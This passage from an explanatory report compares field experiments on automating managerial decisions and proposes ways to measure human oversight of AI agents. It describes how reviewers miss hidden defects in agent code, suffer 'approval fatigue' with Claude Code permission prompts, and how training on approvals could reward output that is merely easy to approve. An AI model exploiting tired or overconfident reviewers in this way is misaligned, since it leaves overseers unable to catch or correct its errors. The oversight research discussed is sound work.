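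Nobody randomly assigned managers to overrule the test more or less often, and the data didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have ignored the test. This possibility is less worrying because green applicants who were passed over and later hired at the same location stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them.

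The result suggests that these firms might gain by giving managers less discretion. But it doesn't measure what would happen if the test alone determined the decision, because no manager had to follow the test.

### When an algorithm replaces the manager's choice

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, measured the effect of replacing managers' choices with an algorithm's. Peru's environmental enforcement agency had 1,405 cases against companies to process in the second half of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 95 legal analysts to receive cases chosen either by their managers or by an algorithm. Separately, they randomised which cases showed a suggested completion date. Choosing cases by algorithm automated a managerial decision, while the dates, which analysts could ignore, were decision support.

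Algorithmic assignment lowered the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, and suggested dates raised it by about 4. Overall, 40 percent of cases finished on time. Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. In the managers' group, an experienced analyst's cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced colleague's, compared with 3 points in the algorithm's group. The algorithm also produced its lists in June, before the agency hired 34 of the analysts, so it could not account for those analysts' strengths.

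This trial has a two-by-two design, and it shows that such a trial may reveal little about interactions. Suggested dates raised timely completion by 5.9 points where managers assigned the cases and by 0.4 points where the algorithm did. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates helped mainly when managers kept their discretion. But the standard error of the 5.5-point difference is 6.0, so the dates may have worked equally well in both groups. Even the algorithm's main effect is uncertain, since chance alone would produce an estimate at least as large 7 percent of the time if the algorithm had no effect.

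The experiment may also overstate how well managers assign cases. The algorithm produced the lists for 56 of the 95 analysts, so managers had fewer people to think about and could match cases more carefully than usual. About 6 percent of cases also moved to a different analyst after the original assignment.

Managers' judgement looks harmful in the hiring study and valuable in Peru. The hiring managers usually didn't supervise the people they chose, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The team leaders in Peru worked with their analysts every day and knew who wrote well or coped under pressure. If that explains the difference, the effect of automating a managerial decision depends on what the manager knows that the software doesn't, and an average over many kinds of decision would be little use.

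### When a machine interviews and a person decides

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so this study also tested decision support.

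Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70 percent of those interviewed by people, an increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to still be in it a month later. The firm's own recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

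One detail complicates the comparison. In the human group, recruiters judged only the interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they judged conversations they had taken no part in. Two things therefore changed together, who asked the questions and whether the judge had been in the room. A further group, in which one recruiter judged another's interviews, would separate them. (Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.)

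Another set of experiments avoids this problem. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) describes one that kept the candidates the same and randomised only whether recruiters saw a report of each candidate's AI interview. A second made the AI interview part of a real hiring process. In both, shortlisted candidates had a final interview with a person who didn't know how they had reached the shortlist. Pass rates were 17.5 to 20 percentage points higher for candidates whom recruiters had shortlisted with the AI's information, though the standard errors were 8.5 to 11.8 points.

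*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that the results of Jabarian and Henkel's experiment can't be extended to software that hires on its own. A recruiter who reads a good transcript may still reject an applicant for a reason the software would miss. The experiment also covered a single recruitment provider and mainly entry-level jobs.

### When only the apparent decision maker changes

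Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Half the pickers got their item lists from a machine and half from a person. The machine group picked 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently and rated the process about one standard deviation fairer.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* explains that the same algorithm chose everyone's lists, and the person only handed them over. The experiment therefore measured the effect of believing that a machine had decided, which is not strong evidence for algorithmic assignment itself. It tested neither decision support nor a switch from human to automated decisions. It was also small, with 50 workers and nearly 4,500 lists, although a second experiment with different workers gave similar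 results.

Workers don't always respond this way. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that some experiments find lower motivation under AI management and others find higher productivity. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a field experiment on software that gives employees feedback on their performance, found strong evidence of two opposing effects. Better analysis made the feedback more useful, but employees thought less of it once they learned it came from AI.

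So even the "automated quotas" in the invented warehouses combine several changes. The software may set a higher target than a supervisor would, workers may respond differently to a machine's target, and the supervisor may lose the power to make exceptions. If a trial replaced a supervisor's target of 200 items an hour with the software's 250, researchers could blame automation for injuries that the extra 50 items caused. Adding a group in which supervisors announced the software's target as their own would help separate the effect of the target's size from the effect of workers knowing that software set it. This would require misleading workers, as happened at Alibaba, so an ethics committee might object.

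These experiments can help estimate the difference between the columns of the table above, but not between its rows, because none of them changed an engineering task.

### How to measure oversight

Injuries and completed cases measure performance. A site could improve on both while its staff became less able to notice or correct a bad decision, so a trial would need separate measures of oversight:

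| Measure | How to work it out |
|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Errors that reviewers report, divided by errors that researchers inserted |
| Time to detection | From when the error takes effect until a person notices it |
| Correct override rate | Wrong decisions that a person replaced with better ones, divided by all wrong decisions |
| Mistaken override rate | Sound decisions that a person replaced with worse ones, divided by all sound decisions |
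| Time to reverse | From when a person notices the error until its effects stop |
| Explanation rate | Share of randomly chosen decisions that the responsible person can explain accurately |

Planted errors are necessary because ordinary records leave out the errors that nobody found. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who made and who caught each error in laboratory teams led by an AI agent. The lead agent made 45 to 61 percent of the errors and caught 41 to 48 percent. These percentages help show who does the checking, but a team that overlooked most of its errors could produce the same ones.

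Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring what they catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each supervise an AI coding agent through six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 percent of these hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. General opinions about oversight are even weaker evidence. In a survey experiment by Rost and Stephany (2026), *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, managers of German firms rated human oversight of AI as slightly more important for complex tasks than for standard ones, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, but that doesn't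 show whether their firms' reviewers catch errors.

Errors are easier to plant in engineering work than in managerial decisions. Researchers can feed a false reading from a stuck float switch into a simulator and wait for the operator to react. People may disagree about what counts as an error in a managerial decision. One solution is to plant a decision that breaks a rule the organisation has already adopted, such as postponing a repair so that the town has no dependable pump in August. A fair test would also put the same errors into plans that a human colleague appears to have written. If reviewers miss 70 percent of the errors in both the program's schedules and the colleague's, the problem is the review rather than the automation.

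Speed and accuracy need separate measurements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new display for checking the work of an agent that browses the web. The participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed something. Average detection time can also improve because people catch fewer errors. A reviewer who catches three errors after 2, 4 and 12 minutes averages 6 minutes, while one who catches the first two just as quickly but never finds the third, hardest one averages 3. Reporting the share of all planted errors caught within a fixed time avoids this problem.

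*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes errors that go unnoticed from errors that people notice too late to prevent the consequences. In one example of an unnoticed error, a coding agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went out with the fault. An error noticed too late might be a program's decision to postpone a repair at the pumping station by 60 days. If the superintendent spots the mistake on day 50 and needs 14 days to get a crew, her review can't bring the repair forward, because the crew would arrive on day 64.

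Whether someone can explain a decision is harder to score. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, proposes that people who approve safety-critical systems write a "Personal Understanding Statement", which sets out what they understand so that others can challenge it. People often think they understand a system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Asking for a prediction is a good test. Under the town's repair formula, if the chance of failure is 10 percent, waiting is cheaper when a failure would cost less than $120,000. A superintendent who understands the formula can work out that a 5 percent chance would raise the limit to $240,000, while one who has only memorised the program's summary probably can't.

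### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

Companies can count overrides easily, and a low number looks reassuring. Take two programs that each make 1,000 decisions, with a reviewer who overrides 20 of them:

| | Good program, careful reviewer | Poor program, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the program | 20 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 20 | 4 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 16 |
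| Override rate | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Wrong decisions left in place | 0 | 196 |

The careless reviewer's choice of 20 decisions was no better than random. A high rate of overruling is just as ambiguous, because the reviewer may be correcting a bad program or making a good program's decisions worse. The hiring managers who overruled the test most often seem to have made its decisions worse, at least on average.

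The number of overrides also depends on how many chances a manager had to make them. Hoffman and colleagues therefore divided each manager's exceptions by the maximum she could have made. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. She has hired a yellow applicant ahead of two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have counted as six, so her exception rate is two out of six, or 33 percent.

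Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so even careful users might have approved nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore tested people on dangerous commands. The participants stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 percent, according to the software site Hyrax.

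A permission sets what the agent may do, so letting a classifier decide whether to grant it is managerial automation. On these figures, the classifier is much better than users at stopping dangerous commands, but a full comparison would also need the number of safe commands that the classifier and the users each blocked by mistake. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the test. The users' results also depend on how the product asks for approval. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they may examine a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

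### When overseeing makes people worse at it

The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". A trial that tested reviewers only in their first half hour would greatly overestimate how well they catch dangerous commands over a longer session.

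A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly. When one trouble-free task came between the open failure and the hidden defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers who switch a function off and on shouldn't measure oversight only immediately after the switch.

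Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage also builds up over longer periods, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills from operators to anyone who supervises AI agents. They also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired reviewers will reward output that is easy to approve.

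That position paper draws on other people's research, so it doesn't measure how fast the decline happens. The experiments above don't establish this either. Anthropic's figures describe fatigue within a session, which might go away after a night's sleep. Dissanayake and colleagues tested each person in a single session, and their participants improved from one round to the next. People with more experience of AI agents did no better or worse at finding the hidden defects, which neither confirms nor rules out a slow loss of skill.

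Mitchell and colleagues suggest regularly planting known errors and watching whether reviewers speed up or disagree less as the work gets harder. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their score on the measure. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors might learn to recognise them and ignore everything else.

To tell lost skill from tiredness, researchers would have to follow people for much longer. A utility with 40 pumping stations could let a program schedule repairs at all of them, but have 20 randomly chosen superintendents draw up the schedule themselves one week a month. After a year, all 40 superintendents would review the same schedules on a Monday morning, when they were rested, and look for planted errors. If those who had kept practising caught more, the utility would know that automating the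 decision had weakened its oversight, and that a week of practice a month could preserve some of it. Adding stations where operators still worked the pumps by hand would show whether automating the engineering task made the loss worse.
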